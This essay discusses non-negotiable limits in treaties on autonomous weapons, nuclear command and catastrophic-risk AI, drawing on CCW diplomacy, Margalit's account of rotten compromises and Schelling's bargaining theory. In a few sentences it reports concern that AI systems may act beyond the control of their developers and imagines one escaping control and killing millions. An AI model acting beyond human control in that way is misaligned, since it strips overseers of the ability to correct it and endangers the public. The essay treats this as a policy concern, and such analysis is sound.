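# Non-negotiable limits in international treaties on military and catastrophic-risk AI

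## What makes a limit non-negotiable

A non-negotiable limit is a prohibition that its supporters will not weaken or waive in return for any concession. Diplomats and journalists usually call it a red line. The bans on torture, slavery and genocide are familiar examples. States bargain over most other treaty terms, as when a government accepts inspections it dislikes because its rival accepts them too. Over the past decade or so, a growing number of governments, officials and campaigners have asked for non-negotiable limits on artificial intelligence (AI), covering weapons that pick their own targets, the part a machine may play in a decision to use nuclear weapons, and AI systems that could help someone kill a great many people or could act beyond human control.

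People who call a limit non-negotiable can mean that it is firm morally, politically or legally, and a limit can be firm in one of these respects but not the others. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in August 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". He gave the warning in a joint statement with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. They also asked states for a legally binding instrument with clear prohibitions. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), Guterres has on other occasions called these weapons both "morally repugnant" and "politically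 unacceptable". Calling them repugnant is a moral judgement, while their political acceptability depends on what governments will tolerate, and a binding instrument would set the limit in law.

### Moral, bargaining and legal senses

In the moral sense, a limit is non-negotiable if nobody ought to trade it away, whatever the other side offers. A limit can be non-negotiable in this sense even if every government ignores it. Spoljaric (2026), for example, claimed in *ICRC president*, a statement to the UN Security Council, that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. The philosopher Avishai Margalit also makes a moral argument of this kind against "rotten compromises", agreements that establish or maintain a political order of systematic cruelty and humiliation.

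In the bargaining sense, a limit is non-negotiable when a party will leave the talks rather than give it up. The party's reasons may be moral, but it may equally be seeking military advantage, facing a hostile parliament at home or bluffing, and outsiders often cannot tell which. States that oppose prohibitions can also be firm in this way. At talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026, Russia, the United States and Israel were the main states holding up agreement, chiefly because they opposed a binding result, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). The meeting ended without a commitment to a binding result. Nobody outside the delegations knows whether some concession might have changed their positions.

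In the legal sense, a rule that states have already accepted is non-negotiable if the parties cannot waive it by a side agreement, suspend it in an emergency or escape it through a reservation. A reservation is a state's declaration, on joining a treaty, that it does not accept a given provision or accepts it only in modified form. A treaty may contain one of these protections without the others. The strongest protection comes from outside any single treaty, from peremptory norms (*jus cogens*), which are rules of international law that no treaty may depart from. Lawyers count the prohibition of torture among them.

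The ban on torture can be called non-negotiable in three different senses. Article 2 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) forbids states to invoke "exceptional circumstances whatsoever", including war and public emergency, to justify torture. The committee that monitors the convention describes the ban as absolute and non-derogable, meaning that no emergency suspends it, in a general comment that the online collection Atlas of Torture reproduces. Many governments also believe that torture is wrong and would refuse to bargain over it, so in ordinary talk the three senses seem the same.

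Suppose two hostile states, neither a party to that convention, are negotiating over prisoners. The first state's delegates sincerely believe that torture is always wrong, but they drop the clause banning it in interrogations when the other side offers to free four hundred captives the next day in return.

A limit can be non-negotiable during treaty talks and still be weak in law. For example, a delegation might have no objection to torture, which its own police practise, but refuse to sign a treaty without a ban on it because the enemy holds the sons of several generals. The delegation could get its ban in a treaty that lets either side suspend it at a month's notice.

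Finally, take a government that thinks torture is sometimes justified and would gladly have sold the clause. It joins the Convention against Torture because a foreign lender has made membership a condition of a loan. Article 2 binds it all the same. (Anyone who holds torture to be wrong always and everywhere will answer that the moral limit existed in each of these cases. So it did, but it did no work in the last two.)

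A minister's announcement of a red line is a poor guide to how the delegation will respond to an offer, and a worse one to what the final text will protect. Even an absolute rule covers only what falls within its definition. Article 1 of the UN Convention against Torture limits torture to severe pain or suffering intentionally inflicted for certain purposes, with the involvement or acquiescence of an official, and excludes pain arising only from lawful sanctions. A state that cannot obtain an exception to a ban can seek a narrower definition instead. Much of the diplomacy over autonomous weapons has taken this form.

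### From mandate to binding treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), which contains the general rules on how states make, alter and leave treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that states often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they intend no binding obligation, though some declarations are treaties. The word "instrument" covers both binding and non-binding texts, so it suits negotiators who have not agreed on which they are writing.

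Work on a new treaty usually starts with a mandate, a decision that gives some body the task of discussing or drafting, and the mandate can exclude a limit before anyone drafts it. Autonomous weapons are discussed under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties that restricts or prohibits weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. In 2023 its parties told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all of them, to develop "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Kmentt (2025), in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes this phrase and explains that the group's work centred on the law of armed conflict, which left the ethics of targeting people, and the use of such systems by police and border guards, largely outside the discussion. Alexander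 Kmentt directs disarmament policy at the Austrian foreign ministry and wants a treaty, so he is a party to the dispute, but his point about scope is sound.

The drafting went slowly. The 2023 decision gave the group ten days of meetings a year, which the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained about in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls for* (2023). The group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, compiled successive drafts known as the rolling text. According to a United Nations transcript, he told a later meeting that the group had adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The report is not binding, but it contains elements that states could use in a treaty.

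Negotiating states adopt a treaty by formally settling its wording, and normally sign it afterward. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind a state to the treaty's obligations, but the state must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. The state consents to be bound when it later ratifies the treaty, and the interval gives its government time to obtain approval at home and pass the laws it needs. Many multilateral treaties enter into force only after a fixed number of states have consented.

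A treaty can take years to enter into force. The UN General Assembly adopted the torture convention in December 1984, and it entered into force in June 1987. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties dates from 1969 but took effect only in January 1980. Even once in force, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't joined, unless that state agrees to them or the rule also becomes part of customary law, which grows out of states' general practice.

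Campaigners on autonomous weapons mostly ask for a protocol, meaning an agreement with specific obligations under a broader framework treaty. In the CCW, the convention supplies the general provisions and its protocols deal with particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a further protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. A state that already belongs to the CCW would still have to accept the new protocol separately.

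### The consensus rule

How states make decisions along this path matters as much as the order of the steps. Under the Vienna Convention, an international conference adopts a treaty text by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The CCW works by consensus, which doesn't require states to vote in favour but allows any one of its 128 parties to block a decision by objecting.

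The rule also applies to procedural matters. In November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting only if the meeting restricted the participation of observers, and the parties ended up meeting informally. Varella (2024) wrote in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that Russia had taken the conference "hostage". She was writing for a disarmament group with a stake in the matter, but Kmentt, a government official, also describes Russian procedural tactics that delayed discussion.

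The consensus rule gives every state the same formal power to block a text, but in practice it favors governments that oppose a prohibition. If neither side gives way, there is no new treaty, which is roughly what the opponents wanted. A government that wants a prohibition can keep out a weak text or a bad clause by holding firm, but it cannot secure the prohibition that way alone. Large majorities in other forums do not change this. In 2023, 164 states backed the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, but under CCW rules a single objection would still have been enough to block it.

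Defenders of consensus make a serious argument that a ban without the states with the largest armed forces would mainly restrain those least likely to build the weapons. Many governments are also reluctant to accept rules that their competitors might ignore. Kmentt thinks this reasoning guarantees standstill. He adds that a state that waits for everyone is meanwhile accepting, for itself or its adversaries, systems it believes would violate the law of armed conflict. That reply is more persuasive to a state that already holds the moral view than to one that doubts the weapons are unlawful.

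### The law of armed conflict and three kinds of AI

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons, so any new treaty would build on existing duties. Three of these come up constantly. Those who plan or carry out an attack must distinguish civilians from combatants and may not aim at civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be disproportionate to the expected military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians, such as verifying the target or attacking at a different time.

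The duty not to target civilians holds however large the military gain. Proportionality instead requires the commander to weigh that gain against expected civilian harm, and it permits some civilian deaths that the commander foresees. One argument for new prohibitions is that a machine cannot do this weighing. Before the November 2026 conference, the UN human rights office questioned whether machines could make the complex assessments that the law requires, according to an explainer by the news outlet Anews. Some governments consider existing IHL adequate and see no need for further binding rules.

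The first kind of AI at issue is autonomous weapons, though some of them contain no AI. Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without human intervention, using sensor data and a stored description of what counts as a target. That person may not know exactly what it will strike, when, or where. A drone whose remote pilot decides when to fire is not an autonomous weapon. The full name in the CCW is lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), and states still dispute the precise definition. Few treaty supporters ask for a ban on all autonomous weapons. JURIST reported that the UN and the ICRC want to prohibit those whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that target people.

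AI raises a different problem in nuclear command, the system of people, sensors, computers and communication links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits the order. AI could enter at any point, from sorting satellite data for signs of a launch to advising a head of government. The limit that states most often discuss is that a human must decide to use the weapons. A machine with no authority to launch could still shape that decision, because a leader who has ten minutes to respond to a false but high-confidence warning may see little choice. States do not settle such questions in the CCW, which deals with conventional weapons.

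General-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, is not designed as a weapon, but people fear that it might help a user make one that causes mass casualties, such as a biological weapon, or that it might act in ways its developers cannot stop. The concern about control now also appears in the debate over weapons. In November 2026 the ICRC argued that rules on autonomous weapons were urgent partly because AI systems were showing a potential to act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them, ABC Color reported. A prohibition is harder to frame for general-purpose AI, because a system that helps a vaccine researcher may also be able to help a poisoner. Some proposals for AI red lines would therefore forbid building or releasing systems with certain abilities, whatever their makers intend.

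As of December 2026, no binding global treaty prohibits any of these three kinds of AI by name. Autonomous weapons have come closest to a negotiation. In November, the CCW's parties gave the expert group a further mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument. Anews reported that they left open whether it will be legally binding.

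## Compromises that should never be made

A morally non-negotiable limit rules out certain agreements altogether. Margalit (2005) tried to identify these agreements in his Tanner Lectures at Stanford University, *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace*, and expanded the account in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010). Margalit, an Israeli philosopher who helped found the Peace Now movement, generally favors compromise. He thinks a government may give up a good deal of justice to get a lasting peace, and he wants the list of forbidden agreements to be short.

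### Politics as economics and politics as religion

People praise politicians for compromising and also denounce them for it. Margalit attributes this to two pictures of politics that compete in our minds. In the economic picture, any good can be traded for another, as in a market. A village that won't give up its well for one sum of money may do so for a larger sum, or for a road. A particular compromise may be a mistake, but compromise is always possible. In the religious picture, some things are holy. Trading them away is a sin, and a believer who even asks what price would be fair has already betrayed them.

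Secular states use both pictures. The French constitution of 1958 declares France secular but also "indivisible", a traditional attribute of God. Moral theories divide in a similar way. Utilitarians will accept any exchange that raises the total good, while Kant and his followers hold that some commands bind us whatever the consequences.

Margalit needs the religious picture, since without it no deal would be forbidden outright, but he is wary of it. When two peoples hold the same land holy, each may agree to a truce while it is weak, but neither can accept a permanent division. He also thinks that having a few fixed points could make people easier to deal with on everything else, because they know exactly what they are protecting, or harder, because they fear every small concession as a step towards losing a fixed point. He says it is hard to tell in advance which effect will be stronger,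 so negotiators can't count on a few red lines to make the remaining issues easier to settle.

### Cruelty combined with humiliation

In the lectures, a compromise is rotten only if it establishes or maintains a political order in which systematic cruelty and humiliation are permanent features. Cruelty here means wilfully causing pain and distress. Humiliation has a stronger meaning than usual, which is treating human beings as if they were not human. The victims are usually not a party to the agreement.

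Margalit (2011), in *Über Kompromisse*, the German translation of his book, gives the Congo as an example of a rotten compromise. In 1884 and 1885, France and the United States made treaties with King Leopold II of Belgium that recognised his rule there in return for trading advantages. By the figures Margalit cites, Leopold's regime enslaved the population and slaughtered half of it, some eight to ten million people. Many other deals are bad but not rotten, such as the sale of Manhattan in 1624 for goods worth 60 guilders. A government may be right to accept a shady, foolish or exploitative deal, given the alternatives.

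Margalit singles out this combination as radical evil because it attacks the basis of morality. He does not say that people dread it most or that it causes the most suffering. Morality, in his sense, concerns how people should treat one another simply because they are human, so it assumes that everyone involved counts as human. Theft breaks a moral rule, but making one person the legal property of another denies that the rules protect that person at all. Margalit likens rotten compromises to treaties that violate peremptory norms. In *Decent Society, Memory, and Compromise*, Margalit (2018) later stated the general principle behind this, that preventing injustice is more urgent and more important than promoting justice.

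The argument explains why such regimes are wrong in a special way, but it gives less reason to think they are worse than everything else. A war between two armies that fully respect each other's humanity could kill more people than a small slave state ever held. Anyone defending the argument has to explain why a diplomat may not accept the slave state to prevent the war. Margalit could answer that we cannot measure the two harms on a single scale. But Thomason, in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, a review with the same title as the book, writes that war attacks shared humanity too. If she is right, the two harms are comparable after all.

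### Munich and the wrong signatory

On 29 September 1938 Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a strip of Czechoslovakia with a largely German population. Hitler promised to make no further territorial demands in Europe. In March 1939 his army seized the rest of the country.

Margalit begins by asking whether the Munich agreement was a compromise. For him, a full compromise is one in which two sides break a deadlock by making concessions to each other, each recognises the other's point of view, and neither coerces the other. Winston Churchill complained that Hitler had conceded almost nothing and had bargained at pistol point. Margalit replies that the coercion fell on Czechoslovakia, which was not a party to the agreement. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, never claimed that anyone had coerced him, and Margalit accepts his view because a threat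 works only through its target's understanding of it. He concludes that Britain and France did compromise, but that Czechoslovakia bore the loss.

Margalit then considers possible reasons for calling the agreement rotten. Chamberlain wanted peace, which was a decent motive. Trusting Hitler was a terrible error, but Margalit regards a factual error as a blunder, not a sin. To test the terms, he imagines the same demand coming from Walther Rathenau, a respected statesman of Germany's democratic Weimar Republic, on the ground that three million Sudeten Germans had a right to self-determination. The argument might be bad, since Czechoslovakia would lose its natural and constructed defences, but it would still be a moral argument. Margalit therefore locates the rottenness in Hitler's being the one who signed. He thinks it should have been clear by 1938 that Nazism rejected shared humanity altogether,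 so any pact with Hitler was a pact with radical evil.

This verdict is hard to reconcile with his definition, because if the terms would have been acceptable from Rathenau, the terms themselves do not seem to have established or maintained an inhuman order. Gillot-Assayag's *Margalit & Limits to Political Compromise* offers a different explanation, that the transfer of territory strengthened the Nazi regime and so intensified its cruelty and humiliation. That fits the definition, but it makes the verdict depend on how much the Sudetenland helped Hitler, whereas the lectures condemn the pact solely because Hitler signed it. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), a talk about the book at the Carnegie Council, Margalit said that Munich was rotten "but not predominantly because of its content", which leaves a little room for her reading.

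### Slavery and the length of a generation

Margalit considers the framers of the US Constitution exceptionally impressive people, so he tests what they agreed. To get a union that included the slave states, the framers allowed the import of slaves to continue until 1808 and required each state to hand over people who had escaped from slavery in another. Starr adds in *Cockroaches and Compromise* that they counted each slave as three-fifths of a person when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, which increased the slave states' power.

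Margalit judges people only against the options that were realistic in their own society. It would be silly to blame Hammurabi, who ruled in Mesopotamia about 4,000 years ago, for failing to abolish slavery. Thomas Jefferson had no such defence, because many people around him already favoured abolition.

The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison called the bargain between North and South "a covenant with death". Margalit's verdict depends on what the framers could expect in good faith. The Constitution did not establish slavery, which already existed, and he thinks the union probably did more in the end to undermine slavery than to maintain it. But the framers could not know that. If the soundest judgement at the time was that union would prolong slavery, the deal was rotten. If they honestly believed that union would end slavery sooner, his verdict still depends on how soon they expected it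 to end.

His upper limit is one generation. He calls this the "desert generation" test, after the Israelites who followed Moses out of Egypt and died before entering the Promised Land. In the 2009 talk he explained that people may sacrifice their own lives for their children's future, as many immigrants do, but nobody may impose that sacrifice on them. Anyone suffering when the deal is signed must have a real prospect of living to see the suffering end.

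James Madison, one of the framers, disliked the import clause and said that a term as long as twenty years would dishonour the nation. He still defended it as an improvement, because under the previous arrangement the states could have imported slaves for ever. Margalit objects that this comparison of the slaves' prospects with and without the Constitution ignores how long they would have to wait.

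I̶f̶ refusal really would have left more people in slavery for longer, Madison's comparison is the one that mattered to them.

But the clause was weaker than this argument implies. As Starr points out, it did nothing for people who were already enslaved, and it did not end the slave trade in 1808. It only stopped Congress from banning the trade before then. Margalit's test requires a prospect of abolition, and the clause offered none. In the talk he said that a promise of abolition by 1808 would have made a very strong case for the union. Because there was no such promise, he called slavery a cockroach in the soup rather than a fly in the ointment. He meant that it ruined the whole Constitution, not just part of it.

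Gutmann and Thompson's *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good* defends a standard close to Madison's, under which each side gives up something valuable and together they improve on the status quo. Starr reports that, in a book, Gutmann and Thompson call the one-generation cut-off arbitrary and ask why a deal that eases inhumane conditions should not also deserve support. Starr concedes that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but replies that a statesman ought to tremble before signing anything that lets an inhumane regime continue, and that a general preference for improvements won't make anyone tremble. Gutmann and Thompson accept that one might reject an improvement because it would block a better one later, a worry that also applies to weak treaties.

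### Whether the limit is absolute

Near the end of his first lecture, Margalit says he overstated his rule that rotten compromises should be avoided "come what may". He now says that one should accept a rotten compromise if it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation, but not in exchange for anything else.

According to the lectures, a government may cross this limit to prevent a greater evil of the same kind, but not for any other benefit. Suppose it can stop a genocide in a neighbouring country only by recognising that country's right to keep a province worked by slaves. It should sign. If the neighbour instead offers cheap oil or a military alliance for the same recognition, the government should refuse, however good the terms.

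The book is stricter than the lectures, at least in its introduction. Margalit tells readers to take "at any price" very literally, and writes that rotten compromises are never justified and can at best be excused. An excuse admits that the act was wrong but reduces the blame. By the book's standard, the government that stops the genocide does wrong, though perhaps forgivably, while the lectures hold that it does the right thing. Yet by Starr's account the book also accepts a rotten compromise that would end an inhuman regime within a generation. Levinson's *Compromise and Constitutionalism*, which applies the idea to American constitutional law, calls such compromises indefensible except, perhaps, "in the most exceptional of conditions". Margalit's followers have to choose between a rule with an exception and a rule that people may sometimes be forgiven for breaking.

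*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Robert Nozick, 1974) distinguishes goals from side constraints. Someone whose goal is to minimise torture will torture one person if that prevents two other acts of torture. Someone who treats the ban on torture as a side constraint will refuse, because the constraint governs her own conduct rather than the amount of torture in the world. Margalit's exception means that his rule works like a goal in extreme cases. Nozick left open whether his own constraints were absolute or could be violated to avert a moral catastrophe.

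In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that soldiers may not deliberately attack civilians except in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is imminent and of an extreme kind, such as a Nazi victory. He thought this could excuse Britain's early bombing of German cities, when it had few other ways to fight, but not the bombing that continued after the danger had receded. He held that a leader who breaks the rule in such an emergency is still guilty, which resembles what Margalit's book says about excuses. But Walzer's exception is for a political community facing disaster, while Margalit's depends on comparing amounts of cruelty and humiliation.

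Threshold deontologists generalise the idea. They hold that certain acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, but that the consequences decide once the stakes pass some very high threshold. Michael Moore has defended such a view about torture, and Larry Alexander has objected that any threshold looks arbitrary. If the threshold is a thousand lives, one may not torture an innocent person to save 999 people but may do so to save 1,000. Margalit's "much worse" is also a threshold, and he does not say how much worse is enough. Many useful boundaries are vague and still leave clear cases on either side, but that won't help a negotiator much when the other side has every reason to exaggerate how bad the alternative would be.

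Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree that depends on how bad the wrong is, how much someone contributes to it, what they know and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. After the 1994 Rwandan genocide, aid agencies fed refugees in camps in Zaire that some of the killers controlled, and so helped the killers as well. Under Lepora and Goodin's approach, an agency could be complicit by staying and still be right to stay. This leaves little room for limits that hold whatever the consequences, but it offers a way to measure contribution, which Margalit's account needs.

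### Stalin, Yalta and what it means to maintain a regime

The philosopher David McCabe, reviewing Margalit's book in Commonweal, asked what it means to "maintain" an inhuman regime. Margalit says that negotiating with an enemy confers legitimacy on it. If legitimacy helps a regime survive, Margalit's rule seems to forbid every agreement with such a regime, yet he approves of the wartime alliance with Stalin. Lepora and Goodin's questions suggest the reply that sending Stalin weapons to fight Hitler may have strengthened his regime as a side effect, while handing him prisoners to punish directly helped him carry out his cruelty.

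Kirshner (2018) makes a related complaint, that Margalit's work shows how tempting it is to treat political compromises like compromises between people who are close to each other. Spouses who compromise are supposed to care about everyone their agreement affects, but governments often don't. We can therefore infer little from one government's recognition of another about how either will treat people who had no part in the negotiations. Margalit does separate political from personal compromise at the outset, though his idea of recognition still draws partly on the personal kind.

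Stalin is the hardest case for Margalit. According to John Gray in The New York Review of Books, Margalit thinks Britain's alliance with Stalin against Hitler was right, even though Stalin had killed far more people than Hitler by June 1941, including about 700,000 in the purge of 1937 and 1938. Margalit's reason is that Soviet communism still promised a classless society for all humanity, while Nazism divided humanity into fixed races and cast some of them out. Gray rejects this distinction. He argues that Lenin denied any moral standing to priests, richer peasants and other groups he thought history had left behind, and spoke of cleaning Russia of "vermin". Gray, like Churchill, considers both regimes radically evil and thinks Britain rightly chose the lesser evil.

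David Runciman, a political theorist writing in The National, worries that Margalit gives Stalin credit for good intentions and for a happy future that never arrived. This seems to contradict the desert generation test, which condemns sacrificing living people to a future society. Margalit can answer that anyone may deal with a regime unless it rejects shared humanity altogether, but that a particular deal is still wrong if it prolongs cruelty for too long. Dealing with Stalin's regime could then be permissible in principle, even if many possible deals with it were not. I see no similar answer to Gray's objection, because it is about what Lenin actually believed.

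 Gray's history would have to be wrong for the distinction to hold.

Margalit does condemn one deal with Stalin, the Yalta agreement of February 1945. According to Gray, he objects that it accepted Soviet rule over Eastern Europe and made possible the forced return of more than two million people to the Soviet Union, most of them soldiers the Germans had captured. His verdict on Eastern Europe is open to doubt. Soviet troops already occupied Poland and the Allies could not have changed that, so it is unclear what the Allies maintained by signing. Margalit answers that they gave legitimacy to a rotten state of affairs.

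Margalit's argument is stronger on the forced returns, which British and American forces carried out themselves and continued until 1947. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, argued that the returns were necessary to get Allied prisoners home safely and to stay on good terms with Moscow. Margalit found no evidence that the Soviet Union had threatened reprisals or that a refusal would have ended the alliance.

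Hoover (2010), in *On compromise and rotten compromise*, argues more broadly that Margalit piles up distinctions without using them rigorously and relies on historical cases about which most people have already made up their minds. It is much harder to judge whether a deal will sustain an inhuman regime while talks are still going on. Hoover suggests the negotiations with Iran over nuclear weapons, or between Uganda's government and rebels, as better tests. In his talk, Margalit said he was offering a moral vocabulary, which could be right even if he had some of the history wrong. This is a reasonable defence against historians, but it doesn't answer Hoover, who wants to see the vocabulary applied to a case that is still open.

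Gillot-Assayag raises a problem with the term "humiliation". People can feel humiliated when they lose an unjust privilege, as some white Southerners did when segregation ended in the United States, and cultures differ about what humiliates. Margalit's lectures contain a good reply, because they define humiliation by how people are treated rather than how they feel. By that definition, desegregation did not humiliate white Southerners, because it did not treat them as nonhuman.

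### From regimes to weapons

Margalit wrote about regimes and said little about weapons. In the introduction to the book, the atomic bomb is part of a personal bargain with the devil, in which Robert Oppenheimer built it in return for the chance to do physics on a grand scale. Asked at the 2009 talk about inhuman regimes with nuclear weapons, Margalit admitted that he had not dealt with the subject well enough. He said that a deal might be permissible if the weapons amounted to coercion, but that he had no recipe. Both that exchange and Hoover's Iranian example concern whether to deal with the weapons' owner. Neither Hoover nor Runciman asks whether the kind of weapon an agreement permits could make it rotten.

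Applying Margalit's account to autonomous weapons would first require connecting the weapon to a lasting political order. A government that used such weapons for years to control a subject population might fit the definition, but a single unlawful strike would not. Margalit also treats cruelty as wilful, so it would have to come from the people who build or use the machine. Humiliation seems easier to show, because some opponents argue that a machine which selects people to kill treats them as objects. But Margalit calls an agreement that contributes to treating humans as nonhumans "indecent", and "rotten" only if it also involves cruelty. On his account, that argument alone would therefore not rule out compromise on these weapons.

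The extension would also need a rule for treaties that ban only some weapons. Such a treaty might keep the others in use by making their use respectable, or it might be the most that states would accept. Madison's comparison and the generation test could lead to different conclusions about it.

Catastrophic accidents fit the account even less well. An AI system could escape human control and kill millions of people without anyone intending cruelty or denying the victims' humanity. Someone who wants an absolute prohibition on building such a system will probably have to argue from the size of the harm, and then explain how large a benefit, or how small a risk, would justify building it.

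## How negotiators take a point off the table

A delegation that declares a point non-negotiable changes what the other side can hope to get, even if the declaration is a bluff. Margalit's lectures illustrate this with Abraham's purchase of a burial place from Ephron in the Book of Genesis. Margalit supposes that the plot is worth 450 silver shekels to Abraham and 200 to Ephron, so the bargaining range, the set of deals that each side prefers to no deal, runs from 200 to 450. The halfway price of 325 would leave each man 125 shekels better off. According to the Bible, they settled on 400, a gain of 50 for Abraham and 200 for Ephron. Margalit points out that Abraham had to bury his wife quickly, while Ephron could wait.

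Suppose Ephron convinces Abraham, before they discuss a price, that he will take no less than 400. The plot is still worth only 200 to Ephron, but the range has shrunk to 400–450. Abraham can pay 400 and gain 50, or walk away and gain nothing, so he pays. If Abraham doesn't believe him, the range stays at 200–450, and Abraham can hold out for 325. If Ephron wrongly thinks Abraham would pay 500 and binds himself to 460, no price suits both of them, and together they lose the 250 shekels they would have gained from a sale.

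A limit on what may be sold at all works differently. Suppose Ephron's father is buried in a cave at the end of the field, and Ephron will not sell the cave to anyone. A richer buyer could meet a price of 460 shekels, but Ephron would refuse even 4,000 for the cave. He and Abraham could still agree on a price for the field without it. In Margalit's terms, the field belongs to the economic picture of politics and the cave to the religious one. But Ephron might call the cave holy merely to get a better price for it.

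### Binding oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a commitment like Ephron's can succeed. Within the bargaining range, each side would rather concede than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so neither has an obvious reason to stop at one price instead of another. Schelling argued that a party can gain by giving up its freedom to concede.

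He imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 but who wants to pay only $16,000. Telling the seller that $16,000 is his limit achieves little, because the seller knows he would pay more. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. The limit is now real, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The seller's best hope is to find the third person and pay him to cancel the bet.

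Governments can also make it harder for themselves to concede. A legislature may fix its delegates' position by law and refuse to revisit it before the talks end, or leaders may stir up public opinion until any concession would look like appeasement. Both methods depend on the other side seeing the constraint, so Schelling expected a party that has no such public to try to keep the talks private. In 2024 Russia demanded that the CCW's annual meeting restrict observers, which would have made it harder for outsiders to report who conceded what, whether or not that was its purpose.

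A negotiator can also protect a point by keeping it off the agenda. Nobody can usefully threaten delegates with a new tariff on wine if their instructions cover only cheese and cars. But separating issues can also prevent a deal, because a concession on another matter is often the only thing one side can offer in return. Schelling describes two neighbours who each think a scout troop is worth eight hours of their time a week. Running it takes ten hours, and one person must do all of it. The troop is worth sixteen hours to the two of them together, yet neither will volunteer unless the other can do something for him in return.

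The worst risk is that both sides commit themselves. If a buyer and a seller each post a letter binding themselves to a price before the other's letter arrives, and the prices are incompatible, there is no sale even though both wanted one. This worries only a party that needs a deal. A state content with existing law does not need one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), because decisions there require consensus and the state can block any change.

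### Why simple lines hold better

A commitment is easier to believe when there is a clear reason to stop at that point. A union cannot convincingly insist on a wage of exactly $2.07½ an hour, since nobody could say why $2.02¼ would be intolerable, but it can insist on a cost-of-living increase that happens to produce that figure. Schelling (1980) makes the same point about retreat in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Someone who has demanded 60 per cent and falls back to 50 can hold firm there, but if he falls back to 49, the other side will assume he is going to keep retreating. An outcome like 50 per cent is a focal point, a conspicuous place to stop that each side expects the other to recognise.

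His best-known example is poison gas, which he says was not used in the Second World War. The enemies could have adopted a partial limit, such as using gas only against soldiers, only by the defending side or only after a warning, and some of these limits might have been fairer or more sensible. But "no gas" raises hardly any questions, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances, which governments at war have few chances to settle. He similarly argues that in the Korean War, a limit on the size of atomic bombs would have been much harder to keep than the limit of using none.

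In another passage, quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling denies that the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of gas, explains by itself why both sides refrained from using it. He says the protocol gave them an agreement they could keep if they chose, and each had reason to keep it because the other could retaliate with gas. His history is too sweeping, since Japan did use gas in China, but that exception supports his point about reciprocity because China had little ability to retaliate.

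Schelling claimed to show where enemies are likely to find such limits, not how often the limits succeed. Other writers think he expected too much of signals. A critic at Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) attacked his belief that North Vietnam would correctly read a limited bombing campaign as proof of American resolve without malice. The objection is that a government contains factions with different interests, and bombing may strengthen some and weaken others. This is a good objection to graded signals, such as destroying a quarter of Hanoi and sparing the rest. It is weaker against a limit such as "no gas", which leaves the factions less to disagree about.

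By this reasoning, a rule that no machine may select a person as a target should hold better than a rule that humans must keep enough control. But even the simpler rule depends on what counts as selecting, and Schelling describes how an opponent can exploit this kind of ambiguity. If one side shows that the key word in the other's commitment has several meanings, the other's supporters can no longer tell whether it has kept its promise. The ambiguity can also help a government that has decided to give way, because it can claim that it never abandoned its principle.

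### Experiments on sincere refusals

Negotiators can do all of this without believing in the limit. Psychologists have studied people who do believe in one, or say they do, by offering them "taboo trade-offs", exchanges of something they hold sacred for money or another ordinary good. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports five studies, two of which tested trade-offs that put a price on sacred values. Participants reacted with moral outrage and "moral cleansing", an effort to reaffirm their own values.

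In one scenario, a hospital administrator could spend a million dollars on a child's life-saving transplant or on the hospital's other needs. Participants condemned him if he chose the other needs. They also thought less of him if he chose the child after long thought than if he did so at once. They treated merely weighing the two as an offence, as in Margalit's religious picture.

People's refusals to trade a sacred value for money may be less firm than their outrage suggests. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept such a trade when someone redescribes it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. For instance, the money a hospital saves by refusing to treat one patient might save others. A government's declared red line could give way in the same way if an ally presented the concession as a way to save civilian lives.

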